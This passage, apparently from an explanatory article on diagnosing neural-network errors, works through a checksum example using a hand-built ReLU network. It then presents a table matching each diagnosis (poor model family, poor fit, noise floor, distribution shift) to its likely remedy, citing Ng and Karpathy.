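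An engineer then tries to build a solution by hand. Let S be the sum of the first seven digits minus the eighth. S lies between −9 and 63, and the number is valid exactly when S is 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60. Three ReLUs can detect one of these values. For 10, the formula is

σ(S − 9) − 2σ(S − 10) + σ(S − 11),

which equals 1 when S is 10 and 0 at every other whole number. Seven such detectors need 21 hidden units, and the engineer sets the output weights of the other 43 to zero.

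The hand-built network has a test error of 2.0%, all of it from wrong labels. The family of 64-unit networks therefore contains the correct rule, and the first conclusion was wrong. The trained network's additional 47.3 points of error are all due to poor fit.

Comparing the two networks' losses shows whether the loss function or the search caused the poor fit. The engineer scales the hand-built network's output so that it gives its answer a probability of 98%, matching its 2.0% error rate. Its average logistic loss is then −0.98 ln 0.98 − 0.02 ln 0.02, or 0.098, while the trained network's is 0.692. The loss is much lower for the right solution, so the poor fit comes from the search. When training continues from the hand-built weights, the error stays at 2.0%.

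Finally, the engineer adds a second output, which is trained to predict S. Starting from random weights, the 64-unit network now reaches a test error of 2.4%. After training, the engineer removes the extra output, leaving the original design with its 641 parameters. The 1,024-unit network has 10,241 parameters and makes almost twice as many errors. The engineer doesn't need to optimize on the test answers, because the hand-built network has already shown how low the error can go.

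### Match the remedy to the verdict

Ng's slides list many possible remedies for a spam filter that uses logistic regression on 100 chosen words and has a test error of 20%. More examples or fewer features would reduce overfitting, while more features or information from the email headers would enlarge the model family. If the optimizer had stalled, more training steps would help, as would Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. A different regularization strength or a support vector machine would change what training minimizes. Ng warns that trying these remedies at random takes a long time and succeeds largely by luck.

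| Verdict | Evidence for it | Remedy | Likely to be wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor family: wrong shape or inputs | Impossibility proof, or a guaranteed search that fails | New features or architecture | More data, longer training |
| Poor family: too few steps in sequence | Proof that the depth is too small | More layers, or room for intermediate steps | More data, a new optimizer |
| Poor fit: too little data | Low training error, and a test error that falls as data are added | More data, regularization, early stopping | Longer training |
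| Poor fit: stalled search | A known member with a lower training loss | Different optimizer, step size or initialization, or extra width | More data, regularization |
| Poor fit: gradient with little information | Success after adding intermediate labels | Denser supervision | More layers |
| Poor fit: wrong surrogate loss | A known member with fewer mistakes but a higher loss | A different loss | A better optimizer |
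| High noise floor | Careful labelers disagree, or inputs lack needed information | Cleaner labels or more informative inputs | A larger model |
| Shifted test data | Low error on unused data from the training source, high error on test data | Training examples from where the model will be used | More data from the old source |

The entries for extra width and regularization depend most on practitioners' experience. Ng finds that a larger network with well-tuned regularization rarely does worse than a smaller one, and Karpathy recommends first finding a model large enough to overfit and then regularizing it. Both argue from examples in their own work rather than from controlled comparisons.

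A wrong choice can waste months, according to Ng. Collecting more data for a poor model family costs money and doesn't lower the best error the family can achieve. The training error may even rise, since a larger sample is harder to fit. Enlarging a network that only needed better training may work, but the larger network requires more computation every time someone uses it. For the parcel company, that would mean about 16 times as much arithmetic for every number it checks. If the problem is a high training error, regularization can make it worse, because it makes the training data harder to fit.
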